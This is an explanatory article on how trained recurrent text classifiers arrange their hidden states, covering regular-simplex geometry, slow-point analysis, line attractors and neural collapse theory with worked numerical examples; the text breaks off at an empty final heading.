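# How trained recurrent classifiers arrange their hidden states: simplex structure, participation ratio and readout alignment

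## What are the hidden states and readout vectors of a recurrent classifier?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it combines the current item with its previous hidden state, a list of numbers with one for each unit, to produce a new hidden state. A recurrent classifier is an RNN with a small output stage that uses the last hidden state to choose among a fixed set of classes. It can read text word by word to classify its sentiment, detect spam or sort news by topic.

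Training adjusts the weights of such a network until its answers are mostly right, but doesn't specify how the network should arrive at them. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, found that in text classifiers with N classes, the hidden states spread over about N-1 dimensions in the shape of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four), and the output weights of each class point towards one corner.

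### From words to class scores

In the simplest RNN, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace back to Elman's work of 1990, the hidden state after word t is

h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t)

where x_t is a vector standing for the word, h_{t-1} is the hidden state after the previous word, and U and V are matrices of trained weights. The function tanh squashes each unit's value into the range from -1 to 1. The same matrices serve at every step, so one network can handle sentences of any length, and since h_{t-1} depends on h_{t-2} and so on back, the first word can in principle still influence the last state.

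Other RNNs use more elaborate updates. All of them fit the general form h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), and four versions of F recur in this literature:

- A vanilla RNN recomputes the whole hidden state at each step with the formula above.
- An update-gate RNN (UGRNN) computes a candidate state c in the same way and blends it with the old one, h_t = g·h_{t-1} + (1-g)·c, where the gate g holds a number between 0 and 1 for each unit.
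- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate, which scales the old state before it enters the candidate.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the memory cell, alongside the hidden state, with gates that control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what passes to the hidden state.

The gates depend on the current word and the previous state. When a unit's gate value in a UGRNN is near 1, the unit keeps its old value almost unchanged, which helps the network preserve information over many words.

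After the last word, at step T, a linear layer converts the final state into one score per class:

y = W h_T + b

Row i of W is the readout vector of class i, written r_i. The score, or logit, of that class is the dot product r_i · h_T plus a constant b_i, so it is high when r_i and the final state h_T are long and point the same way. Class i has a higher score than class j exactly when (r_i - r_j) · h_T + b_i - b_j is positive, so the boundaries between classes are flat in the space of hidden states, however complicated F is.

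Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j). For example, a news item in the conference slides of Aitken and colleagues begins "Olympic champion Kostas Kederis today left hospital", and the possible classes are World, Sports and Business. The network starts from an initial state h_0. It combines h_0 with the vector for "Olympic" to get h_1, then h_1 with the vector for "champion" to get h_2, and so on to the end of the item. Suppose the final state produces logits of 1 for World, 3 for Sports and 0 for Business (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042.

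The cross-entropy loss used in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Here it is 0.17 if the label is Sports and 2.17 if it is World. The training algorithm works backwards through all the steps of the sentence and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Aitken and colleagues also added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends only on the differences between logits.

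### A sentence as a path

The GRUs and UGRNNs that Aitken and colleagues trained on natural text had 256 hidden units. The state of their LSTMs had 512 numbers, including the memory cell, and the networks for toy languages were half as large. A hidden state of 256 numbers is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a sentence is a path through that space with one step per word. The change that a word causes, h_t - h_{t-1}, is called its deflection.

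The explored states are all the points on the paths of many sentences, and the final states are the endpoints of those paths. The two sets can differ in shape because every path starts at the same h_0, and the early points have had few steps in which to move away from it.

Hidden states are hard to understand one unit at a time. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens (roughly, words) of a review and judged the individual traces inscrutable. Principal component analysis (PCA) is more informative. It subtracts the average state, computes the covariance matrix of what remains, and finds that matrix's eigenvectors. The first is the direction along which the states vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining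 variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied PCA to the states from 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions held about 90% of the variance. Before training, the variance in the same networks was spread over many more directions.

If two components hold nearly all the variance, a flat plot along them loses little, and we can reasonably call the cloud roughly two-dimensional. We can measure the dimension by counting the components needed to reach, say, 95% of the variance, or by computing the participation ratio, which combines all the eigenvalues into one effective count. But PCA fits flat subspaces, so it counts a line that bends within a plane as two-dimensional. It also ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance may still determine some of the classifier's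 answers.

### The regular simplex

A regular simplex is a set of N equidistant points, called corners, together with the region between them. Two corners give a line segment, three an equilateral triangle, and four a regular tetrahedron. Each additional corner needs a new dimension, so N corners span N-1 dimensions. Lines from the centre to any two corners meet at an angle of arccos(-1/(N-1)), which is 180 degrees for the segment, 120 for the triangle and about 109.5 for the tetrahedron.

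The points at distance 1 along each of N perpendicular axes form the vertices of a regular simplex. For N = 3 these are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each pair is √2 apart, and all three lie in the plane where the coordinates sum to 1.

Those three points are also the corners of the triangle that contains all possible softmax outputs for three classes, since probabilities are positive and sum to 1. This triangle, called the probability simplex, is easy to confuse with the simplex of hidden states. Softmax places the outputs of every three-class network inside the probability simplex, even if the network is untrained or its hidden states vary in all 256 dimensions. But nothing in F or W confines the hidden states to a plane, let alone to an equilateral triangle, so a triangle of hidden states is an empirical finding about the effect of training.

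### Slow points and memory

The Kederis example comes from AG News, where the average news description is 35 words long. For "Olympic" to influence the final answer, its effect on the hidden state has to last through about thirty more updates. Whether it does depends on what F does to a hidden state when no new evidence arrives.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find out. A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves exactly where it is. A slow point is one that barely moves. To find both, Sussillo and Barak defined a function q that measures the squared speed of the network at any given state, and minimised it numerically from many starting points along the network's own trajectories. For a text classifier with n units, the usual form is

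q(h) = (1/n) ‖h - F(h, 0)‖²

with the zero vector in place of a word. Zero is a fair stand-in for an uninformative word, at least in the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, where the average word vector was almost zero and using it instead did not change the results.

The second step is to approximate F near each slow point by a linear map. The recurrent Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i at the next step per small change in unit j now. If the state sits a small displacement away from the slow point, J multiplies that displacement at every step. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, a displacement therefore shrinks to |λ|^t of its size after t steps. Setting |λ|^t equal to exp(-t/τ) gives the time constant

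τ = 1 / |log|λ||

which is the number of steps after which about 37% of the displacement remains. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 steps, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 gives about 1.4. Over 35 words the first preserves 70% of a displacement, while the second leaves about three parts in a hundred billion. (With |λ| above 1 the displacement grows, and τ describes the growth.)

To integrate evidence, meaning to add it up over a sequence, a network needs eigenvalues close to 1 in the directions that store the running total, and it needs words to push the state in those directions. Each eigenvalue λ of J has a left eigenvector ℓ, which measures how much of a push enters the mode, and a right eigenvector v, the direction in which the push persists. If a word x produces an immediate push J_inp x, where J_inp is the input Jacobian, then the part of that push left in the mode after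 k steps is λ^k v (ℓ · J_inp x).

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on small tasks where the right answer was easy to judge. In one, a network of 1,000 units had to hold three independent bits, each of which an input pulse could flip. They found a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible memories, along with saddle points (stable in most directions and unstable in one) that guided the network from one memory to another. In a second task, which is closer to text classification, a network of 100 units received pulses of varying size at random times and had to output the average of the last two, so it had to hold two continuous quantities. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and each had two directions of very slow decay, with fast decay in all the others. Only two points on the sheet were truly fixed, but the rest drifted too slowly to matter within a trial of about 30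 seconds. Sussillo and Barak concluded that slow points are often enough, since few tasks require unlimited memory and noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks (2025)* criticizes the method, arguing that researchers choose the speed threshold for a "slow" point subjectively and that linear approximations hold locally around fixed points but not around slow ones. Sussillo and Barak had partly anticipated the second objection. They argued that the linear term is informative wherever it is larger than both the leftover drift and the curvature, and they reproduced the moving-average network fairly closely using a separate linear system for each slow point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried several speed thresholds and got similar results. The objection about locality is stronger, as their own sentiment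 networks show.

### One line for two classes

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained all four types of RNN to label reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets: Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In each network they found about 500 slow points that lay along a one-dimensional curve, whose main direction matched the readout weights. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, while the average review was about 175 words long. The next two modes had time constants of around 100 tokens, and the rest decayed faster. The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve, so an early word's effect on the hidden state's position along the curve lasted until the end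 of the review.

This arrangement is an approximate line attractor. The position on the line encodes roughly the number of positive words so far minus the number of negative ones. The simplex pattern also gives a line segment for N = 2. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, later confirmed the same line in a GRU trained on a toy sentiment language, with one eigenvalue very close to 1.

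A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, does well on these datasets. It reached 88.5% accuracy on IMDB, beating all four RNNs. On Yelp it reached 93.4% against the GRU's 95.8%, so the gated networks were probably doing more than counting words. The linearised LSTM missed the true next state by about 10% over a single step, but its errors accumulated over a whole review, and its accuracy fell far below the original LSTM's.

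*The Forward-Backward Disconnect (2026)*, a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but share the layout of their fixed points. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks (2025)*, ordinary training on integration tasks keeps producing line attractors, but the paper also presents networks that solve such a task without moving along slow points. Ordinary training therefore seems biased toward line attractors, even though the task does not require them.

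A recurrent classifier can also store memory outside its hidden state. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, applied the fixed-point method to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 units that runs for 50 internal steps on each picture. With the rest of the machine's memory frozen, the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian had a median size of 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of about half a step. A sentiment network whose hidden state decayed that quickly could not add up the evidence in a review. The Continuous Thought Machine can work with such a short time constant because it computes its answer from a running average, over all the steps, of products between pairs of units, and this average retains information that the hidden state loses.

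## What shape did the hidden states take in trained text classifiers?

Aitken and colleagues found that the hidden states of trained text classifiers use one dimension fewer than the number of classes. A two-class network can label a review by keeping one running difference, which fits on a line. Keeping a separate tally for each class would take three dimensions for three classes and ten for ten, but the trained networks use two and nine. Aitken and colleagues looked first at an artificial language in which the right answer depends only on word counts, and then at real news and encyclopedia text.

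### A language made of evidence words

The toy language for N classes has N+1 words: one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. A document belongs to the class whose evidence word occurs most often in it. Word order doesn't matter, so a network that counts correctly will classify every document correctly, except when there is a tie. Aitken and colleagues trained GRUs and UGRNNs on versions of this language with N from 2 to 10, and repeated the training from ten random initialisations.

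With three classes, two dimensions held more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states, and the states filled an equilateral triangle when plotted along them. With four classes, the states filled a tetrahedron. For every number of classes N up to 10, the first N-1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance.

These percentages give an upper bound on the number of important dimensions, but they don't show that a network uses all N-1 of them, since even a cloud shaped like a line has over 95% of its variance in nine dimensions. A cloud that evenly fills a regular ten-cornered simplex has a ninth of its variance in each direction, so eight components capture about 89% and the ninth is needed to pass 95%. To estimate how many directions the states fill, Aitken and colleagues also tracked the participation ratio as N grew. But they chose their dimension measures partly for how well they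 matched the predicted N-1, so the exact agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the drop from 128 available dimensions (one per unit) to about nine is large enough that any reasonable measure would detect it.

Counting solves the toy language task completely, so a network that does well on it must have found some way to count. The result is informative because it shows how the network lays out the counts.

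### How evidence moves the hidden state

To see how the hidden states were arranged, Aitken and colleagues looked at how single words moved the state. The evidence word for a class moved it towards that class's corner by roughly the same amount each time, while the neutral word hardly moved it.

Constant pushes are enough to produce a simplex. Put the initial state h_0 at the centre, let v_1, ..., v_N be arrows of length 1 from the centre to the corners, and suppose that every evidence word for class i moves the state by exactly d·v_i. After a document with n_i evidence words for each class i, the final state is

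h_T = h_0 + d (n_1 v_1 + n_2 v_2 + ... + n_N v_N)

The vectors from the center of a regular simplex to its vertices add up to zero, so a document with one evidence word for each class returns the hidden state to its starting point. The state therefore records how far the classes are ahead of one another, but not the total amount of evidence. In their conference slides, Aitken and colleagues describe the stored quantities as relative scores.

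Now suppose that each readout vector also has length 1 and points at its own corner. The dot product of two different arrows is -1/(N-1), so the score of class i, measured from the centre, is

s_i = d (N n_i - n) / (N-1)

where n is the total number of evidence words. The class with the highest count always has the highest score. Take d = 1 and three classes A, B and C, and let the document consist of two A words, a neutral word, a B word and another A word. Its scores are 2.5 for A, -0.5 for B and -2 for C. The gaps between the scores are 1.5 times the gaps between the counts.

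The same arithmetic gives the shape of the cloud of final states. If every document has L words, the hidden state can move at most a distance dL towards one corner, and only if every word is evidence for that class. Any mixture of words ends at a weighted average of the corners, which lies inside the simplex. The final states therefore fill a regular simplex when the deflections have equal lengths and equal angles between them. If one class's words produce larger deflections than the others', the simplex stretches towards that class's corner. The deflections can't stay constant indefinitely, because the gates and tanh functions of a GRU or UGRNN keep each unit between -1 and 1, but they can stay approximately constant over documents of moderate length.

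A word can also count as evidence against a class. Google's *Source code for renn.data.synthetic* (2020), from a public library for analysing recurrent networks, defines a related toy language in which each word has a target class and a strength between -2 and 2. Only relative scores matter, so with three classes, a word that adds -1 to the score for A has the same effect on the answer as a word that adds +1 to the scores for both B and C. In the idealised picture, such a word should push the state directly away from corner A. The richer vocabulary of 15 words therefore needs no extra dimension.

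### How the network holds its position

A push to the hidden state is useful only if it lasts, so Aitken and colleagues searched for slow points, where the state changes little from one step to the next. They used Sussillo and Barak's minimisation method, starting from hidden states that the network had visited. The slow points lay in the same region as the hidden states and also formed a simplex, which was a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

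Aitken and colleagues then computed the recurrent Jacobian at the slow points. For three classes it had two eigenvalues close to 1, and for four classes it had three. The corresponding modes lay within the sheet of slow points, while displacements in other directions decayed within a few tokens. So when an evidence word pushes the state, only the part of the push along the sheet remains as the network reads on. They reported these counts of slow modes only for three and four classes. For larger N, the claim that there are N-1 integration modes is an extrapolation, though a natural one given the dimension of the hidden states.

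Counting slow modes also requires a cut-off for the decay rate. In the Yelp network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the second and third modes decayed much faster than the first, but still slowly compared with the length of a typical news item. A network can thus integrate mainly along one direction and still carry other information through a short text.

A very small network shows why N-1 is the natural number of slow modes for a simplex. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, use a network of two units that inhibit each other. Its equation extends directly to N units:

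dx_i/dt = -x_i + max(0, 1 - sum of the other units' activities)

Every state with no negative activities and a total activity of 1 is a fixed point. These states form a line segment for two units, an equilateral triangle for three, and a regular simplex for N. Inside the simplex, the linearised equation has N-1 eigenvalues of 0 and one of -N. In continuous time, an eigenvalue of 0 means that a displacement persists, as an eigenvalue of 1 does for a network that updates in steps. Displacements along the simplex therefore persist, and changes in total activity decay.

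Suppose three such units start at one third each and a brief input adds 0.15 to the first. The total is now too high, so the network lowers every unit by 0.05 and settles. The first unit has gained 0.10 and the other two have lost 0.05 each, so the state has moved straight towards the first corner. If the second and third units then receive the same input in turn, the state returns to the centre. A trained GRU spreads its activity over many more units, and nobody designed its weights for this purpose, but the hidden states that Aitken and colleagues observed move in much the same way.

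The small network works only if its weights are exact. Ságodi and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small change to the weights of the two-unit version destroys the line of fixed points, leaving either one stable point or two stable points with a saddle between them. When they added random noise to the weights of a six-unit model with a ring of fixed points, the ring broke into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points. Gradient descent is very unlikely to find weights that produce a perfect continuum.

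In both cases, though, the state drifted only slowly along the old line or ring. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about smooth continuous-time systems. If a bounded set of fixed points attracts nearby states quickly enough, a small change to the system leaves a slow surface close to the original, with the same topology, that still attracts nearby states. They also prove a kind of converse. If the drift along a slow surface never exceeds a speed η, a change to the system of size at most η would turn the surface into a perfect attractor. The drift speed therefore measures how close a network is to ideal memory. For a classifier, drift is harmless if moving the state from one class's region to another's would take much longer than reading a document.

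Aitken and colleagues mapped this speed across the slow triangle and found that it was lower near the corners than elsewhere, so a state near a corner, where one class is well ahead, should drift less than a state near the middle. They couldn't resolve where any exact fixed points lay. They describe an attractor manifold in their abstract, but their measurements support only an approximate one. The theorem of Ságodi and colleagues is only a guide here, because text classifiers update in discrete steps and no one has shown that they are small perturbations of an ideal simplex.

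The search for slow points started from visited states, so it was likely to find slow points near the cloud of hidden states and could miss others elsewhere. Some of the resemblance between the shape of the slow points and the shape of the hidden states may therefore come from the method. The two shapes needn't match. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, analyse a three-unit decision network that always starts from the same state and settles somewhere on a line of fixed points, but its paths to that line sweep out a surface. In Aitken and colleagues' networks, PCA on the hidden states gives the dimension of the visited region without relying on the slow points.

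Researchers search for slow points with the input set to zero, but a working classifier receives a word at every step. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a 100-unit decision network in which this difference matters. With its sensory input off, the network has a slow line leading to a stable point. A sustained input creates two stable points with an unstable point between them. Which stable point the network reaches depends on which side of the unstable point its state is on, not only on the direction in which the input pushes it along the line. This is less of a problem for a text classifier because its input changes with every word, and the deflections that Aitken and colleagues measured came from actual words.

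### News and encyclopedia text

In real documents, the network has to learn how strongly each word indicates each class, because no class has a single designated evidence word. For example, "champion" may be good evidence for Sports, "shares" for Business and "said" for no class. Aitken and colleagues trained GRUs, UGRNNs and LSTMs, along with their word vectors, on three-class and four-class versions of AG News and DBPedia. The four classes in AG News are World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries sorted by the kind of thing they describe.

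The hidden states mostly took the same shapes as in the toy language, but the shapes were less symmetric. With three classes, the states formed a roughly triangular cloud in two dimensions, and with four classes, a roughly tetrahedral cloud in three dimensions. The slow points were arranged in the same way. Unequal deflections would explain the reduced symmetry, since real words vary in how strongly they indicate a class, and one word can be evidence for two classes.

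The one clear exception was a UGRNN trained on four-class AG News, which arranged its states in a square, with two dimensions instead of three. A linear readout can still tell the square's four corners apart, so a network with this arrangement can classify most documents correctly, but it cannot compare all four classes independently.

The square loses information because evidence for opposite classes cancels. If the corners are numbered 1 to 4 in order, class 1 sits opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. A document with evidence counts of 6, 3, 5 and 0 for the four classes should belong to class 1. On the square, its state moves one step towards corner 1 (6 minus 5) and three steps towards corner 2 (3 minus 0), so the network predicts class 2. A tetrahedron gives the right answer. The error arises only when a document has strong evidence for two opposite classes, so the square causes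 few errors if classes that often share vocabulary sit at neighbouring corners. Aitken and colleagues also made a four-class simplex collapse to a square with strong L2 regularisation.

So hidden states often occupy N-1 dimensions for N classes, but they don't have to, even when the classes have no built-in order. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) gives another example, in which small GRUs sorting voice assistant requests into seven classes needed four components, rather than six, to reach 95% of the variance.

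The low dimension of the natural-text networks doesn't simply follow from their input either. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if the possible input sequences vary along m dimensions, the states of a continuous-time network fill at most m+1 dimensions. For many laboratory tasks m is only 1 or 2, so the network's activity has to be low-dimensional regardless of training. But m can be infinite for an open-ended code such as Morse, and text is much more like Morse code than like a laboratory stimulus. The bound therefore puts no useful limit on the dimension of a news classifier's states, and the flatness of its triangle needs another explanation.

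### How regular is the simplex?

In a regular simplex, all corners are equally far apart. Finding nine dimensions for N = 10 doesn't show this, because any ten points in general position span nine dimensions, however unequal the distances between them.

Aitken and colleagues measured the variance along each principal component, the deflections caused by words, and the eigenvalues at the slow points. They judged the regularity of the cloud of hidden states mostly by eye, from plots for three and four classes. If the states fill a triangle evenly, equal variance along both components means that the triangle is equilateral. But a square or a disc also has equal variances, so the plot is still needed to show that the cloud is a triangle.

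For larger N, no plot can show the whole shape. The evidence for a regular simplex is then the dimension of the hidden states together with the angles between readout vectors, which are close to those of a regular simplex. The angles are indirect evidence because readout vectors are weights, not hidden states. A more direct test would average the final hidden states of each class and compare the distances between all pairs of averages. In a regular simplex, all of these distances (45 for ten classes) would be equal.

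## Why would training produce a regular simplex?

The hidden states use N-1 dimensions and form a roughly regular shape within them, and these two facts need separate explanations. Aitken and colleagues initially expected the hidden states of a three-class network to range over a three-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each class. They attribute the use of two dimensions instead of three to the softmax at the output.

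### The direction that softmax ignores

Their explanation starts with a hypothetical network that counts the evidence words for each class. Its hidden states lie in an N-dimensional space where the N readout vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each evidence word for class i moves the state a fixed distance along readout i, so the final state's coordinates are proportional to the word counts, and the class with the highest count gets the highest logit. This network would classify the toy language correctly using N dimensions.

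But softmax gives the same probabilities when all the logits rise by the same amount, so the network doesn't need the whole tally. If one document has evidence counts of 5, 2 and 1 for the three classes and another has 6, 3 and 2, subtracting each document's average count (2.67 and 3.67) leaves (2.33, -0.67, -1.67) in both cases. Subtracting the average from every coordinate projects the space along the direction (1,1,...,1), which leaves N-1 dimensions. The projection also changes the angles between the readout vectors. Readout i starts with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and ends with (N-1)/N in position i and -1/N elsewhere. The cosine between any two projected readouts is -1/(N-1), as in a regular simplex.

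The triangular outline comes instead from the limited length of the documents. If a document has L words, its three counts are at least 0 and add up to at most L, with neutral words making up the rest. The possible counts therefore lie in a tetrahedron with corners at (0,0,0), (L,0,0), (0,L,0) and (0,0,L). The last three corners form an equilateral triangle when viewed along the direction (1,1,1), and (0,0,0) appears at its centre.

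Suppose that each count could take any value from 0 to L regardless of the other two. The counts would fill a cube. Two opposite corners, (0,0,0) and (L,L,L), would project to the centre, and the other six would form a regular hexagon. Softmax therefore accounts for the flatness of the cloud, but the cloud is a triangle partly because a word for one class takes up a place that a word for another class could have had. The same reasoning predicts a hexagon for a three-class language with separately capped counts, even with the same loss function.

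How often documents reach the corners depends on how the researcher generates them. With three classes and ten-word documents, there are 286 possible sets of word counts. Drawing every word at random from the four-word vocabulary would produce a document containing only class A words about once in a million tries. In their main experiments, Aitken and colleagues gave every possible set of counts the same probability, so such a document would appear about once in 286 tries. They also tried drawing the words at random and found only minor quantitative differences, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the even sampling.

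For a network that adds a fixed vector to its hidden state for each word, N-1 is also the smallest number of dimensions that works. With fewer, the network loses information along some direction other than (1,...,1), so it cannot distinguish some documents that belong to different classes. This happens in the square arrangement of the four-class UGRNN.

Aitken and colleagues offer all this as an intuitive scenario, and it would be incomplete as a proof. Softmax makes the total count useless, but a network could still store the total in a direction that no readout uses, and its loss would be the same. The gradient of the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together, so it doesn't train the network to store the total or to discard it. If the network starts with this surplus dimension, something else, such as L2 regularisation, has to remove it.

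The scenario also assumes the symmetry it is supposed to explain, since the readouts are perpendicular and equally long from the start. If a network's states form an equilateral triangle, we can double the triangle's length along one direction and halve every readout vector along that direction without changing the logits or the loss. The triangle is then no longer equilateral. Training can favour the regular triangle only if it depends on the sizes of the states and readouts as well as their products. For example, if training penalises the sum of their squared sizes, and the states and readouts each contribute 1 along the chosen direction at first, the change raises the penalty from 2 to 4.25. Theories of neural collapse develop this idea.

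### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a regular simplex in networks that classify images. They trained 480 models, covering three architectures and seven datasets with equal numbers of examples per class, and kept training after the networks had fitted almost every training image. They looked at the last-layer features, which are the vectors that enter the final linear layer and so correspond to the final states of a recurrent classifier. As training went on, these features developed four properties:

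- The features of each class shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles, so that they formed a regular simplex.
- The readout vectors lined up with the class means, apart from a common scale factor.
- The classifier's choice came to agree with a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

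Papyan and colleagues named the whole process neural collapse. They proved that if the features have the first two properties, the best linear readout has the other two. A theory of neural collapse therefore mainly has to explain why the features in each class converge to their mean and why the class means form a simplex.

The simplex is the best way to separate noisy classes when the lengths of the class means are limited. Suppose that each of the N means μ_i has length at most 1, and that every feature equals its class mean plus a little random noise of the same strength in all directions. When the noise is very weak, nearly all errors come from the closest pair of means, so the best arrangement makes the smallest distance as large as possible. The squared distances between all pairs satisfy

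Σ_{i<j} ‖μ_i - μ_j‖² = N Σ_i ‖μ_i‖² - ‖Σ_i μ_i‖² ≤ N²

There are N(N-1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2N/(N-1), and the smallest squared distance can't be larger than the average. The smallest reaches this limit only if every mean has length 1, the means add up to zero, and all the distances are equal, which makes the means the vertices of a regular simplex.

Papyan and colleagues proved a fuller version in which the readout can also vary, and found that the regular simplex is the only optimum, apart from rotations. For noise of variance σ², the error rate falls roughly as exp(-β/σ²), and the largest possible β is N/(4(N-1)). With four classes, β is 1/3 for a tetrahedron. A square with corners at the same distance from the centre can also separate the classes, but its β is 1/4, so it tolerates less noise. At σ = 0.2, the exponential is about eight times smaller for the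 tetrahedron than for the square.

This theorem identifies the best arrangement an ideal designer could choose. It doesn't show that gradient descent will find that arrangement, and Papyan and colleagues left this as an open problem.

### What later theory proves

To study training itself, theorists simplified the network. The model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) treats each training example's last-layer feature vector as a free variable that the optimiser can adjust directly. Neural collapse also appeared in numerical experiments with this model, so it doesn't depend on the details of any particular architecture.

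*Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) contains a proof for a version with squared-error loss, an L2 penalty of strength λ_W on the readouts and another of strength λ_H on the features. Let there be N classes with n examples each, and define

c = N √(n λ_H λ_W)

The best solution is a regular simplex with aligned readouts if c is below 1, but if c is above 1, every feature and readout is zero.

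This condition follows from a short calculation. Once all the features in a class coincide and the constants b_i have absorbed the averages, the N class means produce an N-by-N matrix of logits. The loss pulls this matrix towards the identity matrix with 1/N subtracted from every entry. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The target has N-1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0. The penalties reduce each nonzero singular value by c, leaving N-1 values of 1-c. With four classes, 100 examples per class and both penalties at 0.01, c is 0.4 and the three remaining singular values are all 0.6.

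The simplex spans N-1 directions because the target matrix has one zero singular value, and it is regular because the other singular values are equal. They are equal because the problem is symmetric across classes. This symmetry disappears if some classes are rare or resemble one another.

The assumptions are quite strong for a text classifier. Aitken and colleagues used cross-entropy loss and penalised the weights of their networks, not the hidden states directly. The more serious difference is that a recurrent network's final states can't be chosen freely, because the network processes every document one word at a time with the same weights.

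*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of networks trained on modular arithmetic, ties the N-1 count to tasks where the main goal is to separate balanced classes. It also cites recent work on regularised deep models in which the simplex is not always the best solution, because regularisation across several layers can favour arrangements with fewer dimensions. The theory therefore gives good reasons to expect a simplex under particular conditions, but it does not show that a simplex is inevitable.

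### Why evidence in a text classifier stays spread out

In neural collapse, the features of each class gather at one corner of the simplex. But in the text classifiers, the hidden states visited while processing documents fill the simplex's interior. The final states are also spread out, because a document with many more words for one class than for the others ends closer to that class's corner than one with a narrow margin.

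Two ten-word documents with counts of (5,4,1) and (4,5,1) differ by a single word, but the first belongs to class A and the second to class B. In the space of counts, they lie about 1.4 units apart, while the corners for A and B lie about 14.1 units apart. A network that adds the same push for each evidence word will leave these two documents close together on opposite sides of the boundary, whereas complete neural collapse would send them to different corners.

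Class averages can hide this difference. Suppose the final states fill an equilateral triangle evenly. The states in class A occupy a kite-shaped third of the triangle, and their average lies 5/12 of the way from the centre to corner A. By symmetry, the three class averages form a smaller equilateral triangle. The readouts can point exactly at these averages, and choosing the nearest average gives the same class as the readouts. Three of the four properties of neural collapse therefore hold exactly, but about 31% of the variance lies within the classes, where full collapse would leave none.

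So the equal angles and aligned readouts that Aitken and colleagues measured fit both accounts, which differ in how much the final states spread within each class. The choice of documents matters for this comparison because neural collapse can be weaker on test data, as Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) note in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*. Aitken and colleagues plotted the states of test documents, while Papyan and colleagues calculated class means and within-class variance from training images.

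Collapsing before the document ends can also cause a recurrent classifier to make errors. Suppose that after eight words the counts are (5,3,0), and the network moves the state all the way to corner A. The state then no longer shows that A leads by only two words. If three B words follow, the right answer changes to B, but the network can't work this out from the collapsed state. Unless something marks the end of the document, the network has to preserve the margin after every word.

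### Recurrent networks that do collapse

The situation changes when all the evidence comes first. Farrell and colleagues describe a delayed classification task in which a recurrent network receives one high-dimensional input, then runs for several more steps before answering. An untrained network roughly preserves the arrangement of the inputs, while a trained one pulls them together step by step into tight clusters, one for each category.

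Training the output weights alone could have produced perfect accuracy, because a flat boundary already separated the two categories of input. The clusters must therefore come partly from how the network learned. This example is closer to neural collapse than the news classifiers are, and it suggests that recurrence itself doesn't prevent collapse. A text classifier has no comparable pause after the last word during which its final state could settle.

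Deep equilibrium models apply the same layer repeatedly to an unchanging input until the state settles, then compute the answer from that state. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) applies the definitions of neural collapse to these models. Because their input is present from the start, they too can settle without risking losing a running total.

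Language models are further from the balanced setting of the theory. Predicting the next token is classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary, and common tokens vastly outnumber rare ones. A regular simplex with 30,000 corners would also need 29,999 dimensions, far more than a typical hidden layer has. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained transformer language models of different sizes and found that their features moved closer to neural collapse with greater scale and more regularisation, and that this was associated with better generalisation. Networks can therefore move towards collapse even where an exact simplex is impossible. But transformers can look back at earlier words directly, so this result is only weak evidence about how a recurrent network should store evidence.

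### How the training method affects the dimension

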